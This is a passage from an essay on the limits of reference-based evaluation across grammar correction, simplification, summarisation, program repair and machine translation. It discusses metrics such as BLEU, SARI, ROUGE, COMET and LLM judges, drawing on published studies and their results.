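Evaluations of grammar correction, sentence simplification and article summarisation also compare a system's text with one or a few human answers. A correct answer is more likely to score too low when many other correct answers exist and nothing besides the human answers can show that it is correct. Programming tasks also have many correct solutions, but a computer can check those by running them.

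### Correcting learners' grammar

In grammatical error correction, a system corrects sentences written by language learners. A sentence can have many right answers, even though most of it stays as it is. For *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) had ten native speakers of British English correct the same 50 student essays. The ten annotators produced nine different versions of the sentence "Social media has been playing a vital important role in our lives today". One left it unchanged, and others wrote "plays a vital role", "plays an important role" or "plays a vitally important role". Over all the essays, the most active annotator made 5,560 edits and the least active 2,391.

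Scorers for grammatical error correction compute precision and recall as chrF does, but over edits, meaning the replacements, insertions and deletions made to the learner's text. The usual score, F0.5, sets β to 0.5 instead of 2 to favour precision, because a wrong correction does more harm than a missed one. With several references, the scorer uses whichever one gives the highest score for each sentence.

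Bryant and Ng scored each annotator against the others. They also scored CAMB, the best system in a 2014 competition on these essays, against the annotators.

| References | Human annotator | CAMB | CAMB as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 61% |
| 2 | 56.7 | 37.8 | 67% |
| 5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 72% |
| 9 | 72.6 | 53.5 | 74% |

Even with nine references, a competent native speaker scores far below 100. Agreement was highest for errors with few possible corrections, such as noun number and subject–verb agreement, where annotators scored nearly 90 against nine others. Scores were lowest for word choice, word order and conjunctions. Bryant and Ng propose dividing a system's score by the human score, as in the last column, so that systems are judged relative to what people can achieve.

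Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, argue that such rescaling can't work. They collected many corrections of 52 short sentences from crowd workers and estimated how many more there would be, using a statistical method that geneticists use for undiscovered gene variants. They estimated that a sentence of at most 15 words has 1,351 corrections on average. About 74 of these each had a frequency of at least 0.1%, and together they made up three quarters of the corrections people write. The rare corrections were mostly legitimate, since judges accepted even the rarest 78% of the time.

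Choshen and Abend then simulated a perfect corrector, which always gives a valid correction and chooses among the valid ones as people do. Even with twenty references, its correction matched one of them only about half the time. With two references, its F0.5 score was 42, and two real systems scored higher. That figure may be too low for a careful annotator, since Bryant and Ng's annotators averaged 57 when each was scored against two others, but either score would make a flawless system look mediocre.

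The more damaging effect is on what systems learn to do. Suppose a system suspects that a phrase is wrong. If it leaves the phrase alone, it gets credit only if the phrase was right after all. If it makes a correction, it gets credit only if the correction is valid and the references happen to include it. Leaving the phrase alone pays whenever

$$p_{\text{correct}} \cdot p_{\text{coverage}} < 1 - p_{\text{detect}}$$

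Here p_detect is the probability that the phrase is wrong, p_correct the probability that the system finds a valid correction, and p_coverage the probability that a valid correction is among the references. Suppose the system is 80% sure of the error and would find a valid correction 70% of the time, but the references contain only a quarter of the corrections people would make. Correcting then scores 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 on average, while doing nothing scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. So the system scores higher on average by leaving a mistake it could probably have fixed. If the references contained every valid correction, correcting would score 0.7.

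The references cover most of the ways to correct "he go" but few of the ways to replace a clumsy word, so no single scaling factor fits both. Real systems behaved as the inequality predicts. In one human reference, 36 sentences had six changed words, while no system changed six words in more than five sentences. Systems came closest to human correction rates on spelling and noun plurals, and fell furthest behind on choosing verbs and nouns. Choshen and Abend used references to pick the best of one system's 100 suggestions for each sentence, and the picks had more changes when they added references. They say low coverage may not be the original reason systems make too few changes. They note that comparing metrics with human rankings would not reveal the problem if all the systems undercorrect equally.

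Language models in 2026 edit more freely, but comparing their output with references still underrates them. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, examined 1,730 corrections in which a version of GPT-4o trained for the task differed from the reference. Judges preferred the model's correction in 36% of cases, rated the two equally valid in 38% and preferred the reference in 26%. Two language models decided the 64% of cases on which they agreed, and they may favour the phrasing of another language model. But people decided the rest, and the paper's figures imply that they preferred the reference in only 18% of those cases.

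The extra training raised GPT-4o's F0.5 from 46 to 66 on essays from the collection it was trained on. Labib and colleagues treat this gain as better correction, but some of it may come from the model learning the habits of those particular annotators, which would also raise the score.

Other recent work changes what counts as a match. *JELV* (2025) trains a program to judge single edits and counts any edit the program accepts as correct, even if it appears in no reference. In an example in *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026), strict matching recognises only one of a system's four edits, so the paper gives partial credit for similar edits. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) finds that reference-based metrics often agree less with human judgements when the test includes rewrites for fluency.

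### SARI and simplification

Text simplification makes a sentence easier to read while keeping its meaning. Choshen and Abend estimated 2,636 valid simplifications per sentence. Those that occur at least 0.1% of the time made up only 42% of what people write, compared with 75% for grammar correction.

BLEU suits this task badly, because a system that returns the sentence unchanged shares most of its words with the reference. The usual metric is SARI, which also uses the original sentence. It checks which n-grams the system kept, deleted and added, compares each group with what the reference writer kept, deleted and added, and averages the three F-scores. Take this example, counting single words only:

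- Original: "The train had been cancelled owing to adverse weather"
- Reference: "The train was cancelled because of bad weather"
- Candidate: "The train did not run because of bad weather"

The candidate keeps three of the four words that the reference keeps, and no others (F = 0.86). It deletes all five words that the reference deletes, plus "cancelled" (F = 0.91). It adds six words, three of which are among the four that the reference adds (F = 0.60). The average is 0.79, so this good simplification loses about a fifth of the score because it uses "did not run".

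Returning the original unchanged scores 0.21. Cutting the last two words, which leaves "The train had been cancelled owing to", scores 0.28, because the reference also omits "adverse". *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023) also reports high SARI scores from cutting the last 20% of every sentence.

Adding references helps less than one would expect. SARI, a metric for text simplification, combines all the references, so a candidate identical to one of them doesn't get a perfect score. Choshen and Abend's simulated perfect simplifier scored about 0.45 on SARI, however many references they used.

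To see what simplifiers actually do, Heineman, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Dancing Between Success and Failure*, developed SALSA, a scheme for labelling the individual edits. It is the counterpart of strategy annotation in translation, except that it records the type of edit and its success together. An annotator works in four steps:

1. Mark each edit as an insertion, deletion, substitution, reordering, sentence split or change of structure.
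2. Say whether the edit leaves the reader with less, more, the same or different information.
3. Assign one of 21 types, which include successes, failures and trivial changes.
4. Rate how much a success helps or how serious a failure is, from 1 to 3.

Rewriting a mention of a published interview with Piers Morgan as "Piers Morgan interviewed Ronaldo" successfully changes the sentence's structure. But an otherwise helpful paraphrase can contain an error. GPT-4 simplified a sentence about grocery inflation reaching 17.1% by writing that the cost of groceries had increased to "a record 17.1%", which confuses a rate of increase with a price.

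Six trained students labelled 840 simplifications written by models and people. Versions of the T5 model made few changes and got many of them wrong. MUSS, another trained simplifier, made more varied edits but with far more errors. GPT-3.5 did best in the main group, with errors in 9% of its edits when its prompt included examples, compared with 6% for the human writers. It tended to add explanations and change single words, whereas people generalised, and deleted or rephrased whole clauses.

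A single score can't show any of this, and the usual metrics didn't follow the overall ratings either. Heineman and colleagues combined the ratings into one score for each of 140 simplifications and correlated those scores with the metrics. All the metrics in this table used two human references.

| Metric | Successful edits | Failed edits | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
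| SARI | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| COMET (trained on marked errors) | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| LENS | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

With 140 texts, a correlation below about 0.17 could easily be due to chance. Only LENS, which was trained on human ratings of simplifications, is clearly above that, and it mostly tracked changes in wording and sentence structure. No metric in the table did well on successful edits that explain or generalise an idea.

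The counts also depend on uncertain labels. Annotators agreed well on what had been deleted (an alpha of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on structural changes (0.25). "Bad deletions" made up 35% of the human writers' errors, but annotators often disagreed about whether the missing detail mattered, as with a description of a film director whom some readers already know.

Researchers still use the old metrics. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes a competition that used SARI as its main automatic metric, alongside human evaluation. A popular reimplementation of SARI gives significantly different scores for some passages. The organisers used the original program because, as far as they knew, it was the only one whose scores had been shown to correlate with human judgements. *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based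 Scientific Text Simplification* (2025), a competition entry, reports BLEU but warns that it penalises wording that differs from the reference even when the change is an improvement.

LLM judges are not yet a safe replacement. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of German simplification, the judges gave 40 to 100 points to a group of texts that people had rated below 20. Their ratings for simplicity and preserved meaning were also strongly correlated (r = 0.82), while those of human graders were only weakly correlated (r = 0.25). The LLM ratings don't seem to reflect that a text can be very simple because it leaves out half the content.

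### Summaries that people preferred

Valid summaries of a text can vary more than valid translations of it, because the writer of a summary also decides what to include. The standard metric for summaries is ROUGE, which counts n-grams shared with a human summary. One version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3, given only an instruction to summarise the article in a set number of sentences, with two systems trained on standard summarisation data. For 100 recent articles each from CNN and the BBC, three people per article picked the best and worst summaries. The paper computed automatic scores separately, on 500 older articles from each standard test set, including XSum, which is made from BBC articles.

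| System | CNN: chosen as best | CNN: ROUGE-L | BBC: chosen as best | XSum: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |

For the BBC style, the metric reverses the human order exactly. BLEU and BERTScore also put GPT-3 last there.

The references are part of the explanation. The CNN references are the bullet points the site printed beside its articles, and each XSum reference is the article's first sentence. BRIO had learned to write in these styles, and GPT-3 had not. Results on the fourth test set, Newsroom, support this, since it was the only one T0 had not trained on and the only one on which GPT-3 beat T0 on ROUGE. A milder form of this effect occurs in translation when a system learns from translators who write like the reference translator.

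Seven summarization metrics that use the article instead of a reference did no better than reference-based metrics at reproducing the human ranking. Some of the seven had been trained with the same reference summaries as examples of good summaries.

Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, found that 79% of the summarisation papers they surveyed from recent conferences still used ROUGE. When they scored human summaries against other human summaries of the same text, the average ROUGE-L was only 25 to 29 on three collections. On one collection, the choice of reference summary moved the ROUGE-1 score, which counts single words, by about 35 points on average, while the gap between the best and worst system on a text was under 20. Rankings based on a single reference therefore often changed when they used a different one.

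Additional references made the rankings more stable. For summaries by four language models, however, they didn't improve the correlations between human judgments and ROUGE or the other metrics, and these correlations were weak or absent.

Human preference has changed. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on Chinese literary texts, science news, general news, recorded talks and EU law. Annotators ranked the human summary above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. They rated the human summaries more informative and faithful, while GPT and Claude wrote more coherently.

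Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured the machines because a single overall judgement mixes fluency with content. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own win rates also come from overall rankings. Their annotators also rated informativeness and faithfulness separately, which may have made them pay more attention to content. The references probably matter as much, since a bullet point beside a news story is easier to beat than a carefully written summary. Goyal and colleagues' result about metrics therefore still holds, but their result about preferences doesn't extend to summaries in general.

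### Programs, which a computer can run

Programmers can write the same function in many ways. To add 1 to every number in a list `l`, the reference solution might be `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. The solution `return list(map(lambda n: n + 1, l))` is also correct but looks quite different, while `return [i - 1 for i in l]` is wrong but differs from the reference by only one character. As with candidates A and B for the train sentence, a metric that counts matching text scores the wrong solution higher.

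Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed the same problem in code generation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, they compared the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect solutions to four randomly chosen problems, all written by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and incorrect solutions often scored higher than correct ones.

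They ran the programs instead. The 164 problems in their test set, HumanEval, have an average of 7.7 *unit tests* each, which call the function with a given input and check only the result, not the wording of the code. If the input is [1, 2, 3], the output must be [2, 3, 4]. Both correct solutions pass, and the one with the minus sign fails because it returns [0, 1, 2].

In 2026 the standard problems are larger. In SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, a system must repair a real fault in existing software, and the benchmark runs the developers' own tests on the repair. Many different repairs can pass. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) has 27,749 repairs that pass the official tests for 619 tasks, or about 45 per task, after near-duplicates are removed.

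But a test accepts every working alternative and rejects every wrong one only if it checks exactly what the task asks for. Some tests check too little and let wrong code repairs pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one manual analysis in which 12.75% of a system's repairs were wrong yet passed, and another in which an average of 7.8% of passing repairs were wrong across three systems. To catch such errors, *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds stricter tests, which reject 2,184 of 11,041 repairs that had passed.

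Stricter tests can also end up depending on the reference. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS developers found that their new tests for 53 of 500 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the reference repair, and revised or removed those tests. An OpenAI audit of 138 tasks in the same benchmark also found tests that required a particular implementation or something the task description never mentioned. For instance, a test might require the exact wording of an error message that the programmer was free to choose.

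*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) uses language models to flag tasks whose tests would reject a reasonable correct repair. On flagged tasks, 90% of the failing repairs failed only the tests for the fault itself, compared with 51% on unflagged tasks. This is consistent with tests that are too narrow, though a repair that breaks nothing else can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues' argument against BLEU still holds, but running a program can also lead to a correct answer being rejected if the tests are too narrow.

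### Why translation has no such test

| Task | Valid answers | How to check one without the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | about 1,350 per short sentence | a fluent speaker reads it |
| Simplification | about 2,640 per sentence | a reader compares it with the original |
| Summarisation | no estimate | a reader compares it with the whole article |
| Translation | hundreds of billions per 24-word sentence | someone who knows both languages compares it with the source |
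| Program repair | about 45 collected per task, with no upper limit | a computer runs the tests |

The counts come from different methods, so only their rough size is meaningful. The last column shows why programs are easier to score. The counts don't explain this, because a program can have any number of correct versions.

A computer can run a program and compare its output with the required output, however the code is written. Translations can't be checked this way, because they are meant to make a reader understand something, and a computer can't test a reader's understanding by running the text.

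The nearest equivalent is to ask readers questions. "Will the train run?" would separate the two candidates, because a reader of A would answer no and a reader of B would answer yes, but late. However, someone has to write questions for every passage, a person or a model has to answer them, and someone has to judge the answers, which are also text. The questions also cover only what their writer thought of, and they would rarely catch a wrong tone or a clumsy sentence.

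The test suite that Avramidis and colleagues used is closer to unit tests, because its rules can accept or reject many translations automatically. But these rules have to describe acceptable wordings in advance, so a linguist has to read any translation whose wording the rules don't cover.

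## Scoring without a human reference

A person who knows both languages can check a translation against the source without a reference, and reference-free metrics and LLM judges try to automate that check. BLEU marks down "They told me the train was cancelled" because it shares few word sequences with the reference. A program that never receives a reference can't mark the sentence down for that reason, but it may do so for another, for instance because few of the examples it learned from were translated as freely.

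### From source and candidate to a score

The simplest reference-free metric is COMET with the reference taken out. The language model turns the source and the candidate into the vectors *s* and *h*, and a small network learns to predict human ratings from

$$x = [\,s;\ h;\ |h-s|;\ h \odot s\,]$$

*COMET-poly* (Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) extends the source-only version of COMET, as described below. COMETKiwi, the best-known relative of that version, feeds the source and the candidate to the language model as one text, so the model can relate words in one directly to words in the other. The source-only version of MetricX-24, often called MetricX-QE, gives error scores from 0 to 25.

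An LLM judge needs a prompt, such as one from the GEMBA family, instead of training on ratings. With GEMBA-DA, the model rates the translation. With GEMBA-MQM, it receives three worked examples and marks the errors in the translation, which a program then converts into a score. A common weighting deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor one. If the judge marks the train sentence correctly, candidate A loses no points and candidate B loses five for "delayed". The correct translation then scores higher, which it did not under BLEU or chrF++.

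*TASER* (Maheswaran, Carini et al., 2025) used OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. The prompt names the two languages and includes the source, the candidate, instructions on what to look for and, optionally, a reference. Detailed instructions worked better with o3 than the open-ended prompts that had suited older models. Letting o3 reason for longer made no real difference.

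### The same metrics with and without a reference

Maheswaran and colleagues compared TASER with other metrics on WMT's 2024 data for English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. Several metrics come in versions with and without a reference, so the results show how much accuracy each one loses without it. System-level figures are soft pairwise accuracy, and segment-level figures are accuracy with ties.

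| Metric | System level, with reference | System level, without | Segment level, with reference | Segment level, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER (o3, low effort) | 0.864 | 0.872 | 0.581 | 0.584 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.856 | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.580 |
| xCOMET | 0.861 | 0.833 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| COMET-22 / COMETKiwi | 0.824 | 0.733 | 0.554 | 0.547 |

The learned metrics all did worse without the reference. COMETKiwi fell slightly below the candidate-only sentinel at system level (0.739). o3 did marginally better without it, but the difference is too small to mean much. Its result still suggests that a strong enough model can get the information it needs from the source, where weaker metrics need a reference.

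This is good evidence for dropping the reference, at least with a strong judge. All the reference-free versions in the table also did better than BLEU, which uses a reference and scored 0.663 at system level and 0.515 at segment level. Mistakes in references are common, and they can't affect a judge that works from the source.

Maheswaran and colleagues caution that o3 may have seen the 2024 data in training. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues also found that reference-based baselines beat large language models on single segments.

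### Literary translation without references

Those figures measure agreement with human ratings across all kinds of translations. Literary translation is a harder test because good literary translators depart further from the source. Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, took 188 paragraphs from English and German literature, with published human translations, and added the output of nine machine translation systems. They assumed a sound evaluation should rank the published translation first. The table shows how often each method ranked the published translation above the best machine translations.

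| Method | Human translation preferred |
|---|---|
| Professional translators, rating from 0 to 6 | 94.4% |
| Students, picking the best and worst version | 82.1% |
| Students, marking errors | 42.7% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 21.3% |
| xCOMET-XL | 15.6% |
| GEMBA-MQM, with a prompt adapted to literature | 9.6% |
| GEMBA-MQM, with the original prompt | 5.4% |

The students' best-and-worst choices ranged from 66.7% to 95% depending on the language pair. The paper's abstract gives a slightly higher range for this method, 80% to 100%, and a lower figure for the metrics, at most 20%.

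Zhang and colleagues used only reference-free metrics because most literary works have no existing translation to compare with. The metrics therefore can't have failed by penalizing distance from a reference, although the study doesn't show whether a reference would have helped.

GEMBA-MQM with the literary prompt scored both GPT-4o and Google Translate above the human translators. Its judge was GPT-4o mini, and language models tend to favour their own kind of output, but that wouldn't explain the score for Google Translate. Another possible cause is a preference for literal translation. Zhang and colleagues compared the sentence structure of each translation with that of its source, and the human translations were the least similar, at 0.21, compared with 0.27 for DeepL.

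Error marking is probably part of the problem too, because it gives no credit for a good phrase. Students who marked errors preferred the human version only about half as often as students who picked the best translation. The students found no errors in 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations, yet these still fell short of the human versions in wording or style. Professional translators also told Zhang and colleagues that they sometimes leave something out or shift the meaning slightly on purpose, to get a better effect in the target language. A person or program that checks the translation against the source is likely to mark such a choice as an accuracy error. A valid alternative then loses points for departing from the source, even though no reference is used.

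xCOMET had a further quirk. Its scores fell as translations got longer, with correlations of about −0.4. Longer passages leave more room for mistakes, which may account for some of this, but a translator who spells things out for the reader could lose points as well.

A stronger judge doesn't eliminate the problem. Judges have improved since 2024, and GPT-4o mini was a small model even then, but in the study by Gerrits and colleagues, GPT-5.2 marked as errors many solutions that professional translators had praised.

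### Other candidates instead of a reference

People who rate translations usually see several versions of the same passage. Züfle and colleagues gave COMET the same advantage. Their metric, COMET-poly, scores a candidate *h* together with another system's translation *t*, whose vector adds three pieces to *x*:

$$[\,t;\ |t-h|;\ t \odot h\,]$$

These are the same three pieces that a reference contributes in ordinary COMET. But in training, *t* is a machine translation of uncertain quality, so the network can't learn to treat it as correct. If the train is cancelled in *h* but delayed in *t*, the mismatch suggests that one of them is wrong, but the network needs the source to determine which.

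Züfle and colleagues trained each version from scratch and used Kendall's tau to measure its agreement with human ratings of WMT's 2024 translations. The program picked the most similar other translation as *t*.

| Inputs besides the source and candidate | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.079 | 0.166 |
| one other candidate | 0.127 | 0.180 |
| one other candidate and its human rating | 0.207 | 0.243 |

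The figures are low because they come from small models built for the comparison, and they can't be compared with the tau values in earlier sections. Adding one other candidate translation closed more than half of the gap to the version with a reference, though Züfle and colleagues conclude that extra candidates can't fully replace references. But a candidate with a human rating helped more than an unrated reference (0.207 against 0.166), which is useful when a new system is added to a benchmark whose older outputs people have already rated.

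COMET-poly could also miss valid free translations. If most of the other candidates are literal, a free translation will stand out from them, just as it does from a literal reference. In the literary study, GPT-4o, DeepL and Google Translate used much of the same vocabulary, and the human translators shared the least with anyone. Züfle and colleagues' figures don't separate free translations from literal ones, so the size of this effect is unknown.

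LLM judges can also compare candidates directly. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, the model receives the source and two translations and must choose the better one. It must ignore their order and length and check how well each one follows the instructions for the job. The prompt contains no reference, but it includes the job's instructions, which affect BLEU and chrF++ scores only through the reference translator's choices.

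### The slow bird and the early bird

*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that an LLM judge, GPT-5-nano, gives translations with and without a reference. The test sentences come from novels in five languages and contain culture-specific items, such as proverbs, customs and units of measurement. GPT-5-nano rated five qualities, including fidelity and naturalness, from 1 to 7. Two professional bilinguals used the same scales to rate 100 translations in each of the twelve directions.

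Giving the judge the reference improved its agreement with the professionals on all five qualities, but by only 0.02 to 0.05 on Kendall's tau. The largest gain was for fidelity, from 0.41 to 0.46. The two professionals' agreement with each other ranged from 0.42 to 0.49, so there wasn't much room for improvement.

Yuan and colleagues also describe individual cases, which are more revealing. They chose these to illustrate the effect of a reference, so the cases don't show how common that effect is. All four sources are Chinese, and each row concerns a different quality.

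| In the source | Translation | Score without reference | Score with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *li*, a distance of about 500 metres | "miles" | 6 | 3 |
| *jin*, a weight of about 500 grams | "jin" | 2 | 6 |
| *niangjia*, the family a married woman was born into | "her family" | 6 | 3 |
| a proverb about a slow bird | "the early bird" | 7 | 4 |

The reference clearly helped in the *li* case. A mile is more than three times as long as a *li*, and GPT-5-nano missed the mistake when it had only the source.

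GPT-5-nano penalized a translation for keeping the Chinese unit *jin*, which is a valid choice. Without a reference, it scored the translation 2 and suggested kilograms. It raised the score to 6 when given a reference that also used "jin". Yuan and colleagues take this as confirmation that keeping the unit was the right strategy in this context, but the reference shows only that one translator kept it. Their own definition of fidelity gives "about five kilometers", a converted unit, as a good translation of ten *li*. If the reference had converted *jin* to kilograms instead, the score would probably have stayed low.

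The hardest case is the proverb about the slow bird, which sets off before the others because it is slow. Chinese speakers use the saying modestly about themselves. GPT-5-nano gave "the early bird" full marks for cultural adaptation because it is a familiar English idiom. When given a reference that kept the slow bird, it lowered the score to 4. Yuan and colleagues think the reference exposed a real loss, since the English idiom drops both the image and the modesty.

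The opposite reading is that "the early bird" is a legitimate adaptation and that GPT-5-nano lowered its score because the reference translator had made a different choice. The study's own definitions partly support this. Its example of good cultural adaptation is translating a Chinese saying about the warlord Cao Cao as "speak of the devil", which drops the original image completely, so losing the bird can't be a fault by that standard.

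The English proverb praises people who start early, while the Chinese one explains why a slow person has to, so the translation loses the modesty. A score of 4 is fair if the character is belittling their own ability, but harsh if they only want everyone to get going. Scoring "I'm slow, so I'd better start early" against the same reference would help show what GPT-5-nano was responding to, because this translation keeps the modesty but drops the bird. A high score would suggest that GPT-5-nano had compared meanings, and a low one that it had compared wordings.

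### References that no person wrote

WMT made references an optional input to its 2026 evaluation task. Some language pairs had references that people made by correcting machine translations, and others had *pseudo-references*, which a program selected from machine translations.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) builds its pseudo-references from machine translations. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with several prompts, which gave up to 26 candidates per document. Three reference-free metrics, MetricX-24, COMETKiwi and xCOMET, scored every candidate. A program then picked one translation of each document, and GPT-5.5 could repair it if it looked weak. The procedure depends on the reference-free scores being right.

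At first, the program picked the candidate with the best average rank on MetricX and COMETKiwi. A language identifier flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected documents as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were Indonesian documents that it had mistaken for Malay. Most of the rest were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Belarusian (63 of 198 documents), Kazakh (54 of 198) or Armenian (14 of 198).

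One of the Kazakh documents is film dialogue about a phone call. The prompt explicitly asked for Kazakh, but one model answered in Russian. Its translation had a MetricX error score of 1.65, better than the 2.58 of the Kazakh translation that the program eventually chose. The Russian translation also scored best on the other two metrics, so weighting the three differently wouldn't have helped. These metrics compare meaning across languages, so they can give a good score to an accurate translation in the wrong language.

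Kanojia and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty to the selection score:

$$F(c) = \frac{\mu - m(c)}{\sigma} - \lambda\,p(c)$$

Here m(c) is the candidate's MetricX score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that document. The penalty term p(c) is the identifier's confidence that the candidate is in a wrong language, and 0 if the language is right. In the Kazakh example, μ is 8.42 and σ is 8.21, so the Russian translation scores 0.82 before the penalty and the Kazakh one 0.71. The identifier gave the Russian translation a confidence of 1, so with λ set to 3 its score drops to −2.18. Over the whole collection, the penalty reduced the number of flagged documents to zero.

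When a program took the three best candidates and kept the one most similar to the other two, 87 flagged documents still remained, because several models had made the same mistake, which made their translations more similar to each other. COMET-poly has a similar weakness if the other candidates share an error.

Even after the language check, some pseudo-references were much worse than others. WMT's annotators rated them as if they came from a competing system. On the 100-point scale, the references were within two points of the strongest systems when the program had picked a translation by one of the leading general models, but 14 to 17 points worse when it had picked one by an open model built for translation. MetricX gave those open models good scores that human ratings didn't confirm. Kanojia and colleagues note that developers may have tuned such models on the same family of metrics.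 On WMT's 2025 ratings, the three metrics identified the better of two translations only 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even so, chrF ranked systems about as well with the pseudo-references as with human references. Kanojia and colleagues used it to score 30 systems on 1,363 segments that also had a human translation made from scratch. Its ranking agreed with the human ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human references. The test covered only chrF and only language pairs with human references, which excludes Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian.

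A metric can also rank systems well overall and still be biased towards one of them. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of the pseudo-references and got the highest chrF score, but came eighth in the human ranking. Other systems lost points for wording things differently from GPT-5.5. Scoring against a human reference has the same problem, but here one of the systems being scored had written some of the references.

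### What the reference was supplying

The mistakes that reappeared without a reference, such as Russian for Kazakh and miles for *li*, are ones a bilingual reader would notice at once. A human reference guards against them because the translator knew which language to write in and what a *li* is. It also supplies names and terms that a model may not know, such as the place names that the source-only MetricX-24 failed on in the test suite by Avramidis and colleagues.

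A program can get some of this information without a reference. A language identifier can check the language, and a glossary can list the accepted names. For 2026, WMT also lets metrics use the instructions that the translation systems received, along with screenshots and videos for some of the texts. An instruction not to convert units would be a more reliable guide than a reference to whether "just under 5 kilometres" is acceptable for "3 miles", because a reference shows only what one translator did.

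None of these substitutes stops a judge from marking down a translation for being free. Running the same judge with and without the reference at least helps find passages where this may be happening. In Yuan and colleagues' examples, a large change in the score pointed to a wrong unit, a missing shade of meaning or a choice that only one translator made. Someone who knows both languages would have to read the passage to tell which, but would have far fewer passages to read.
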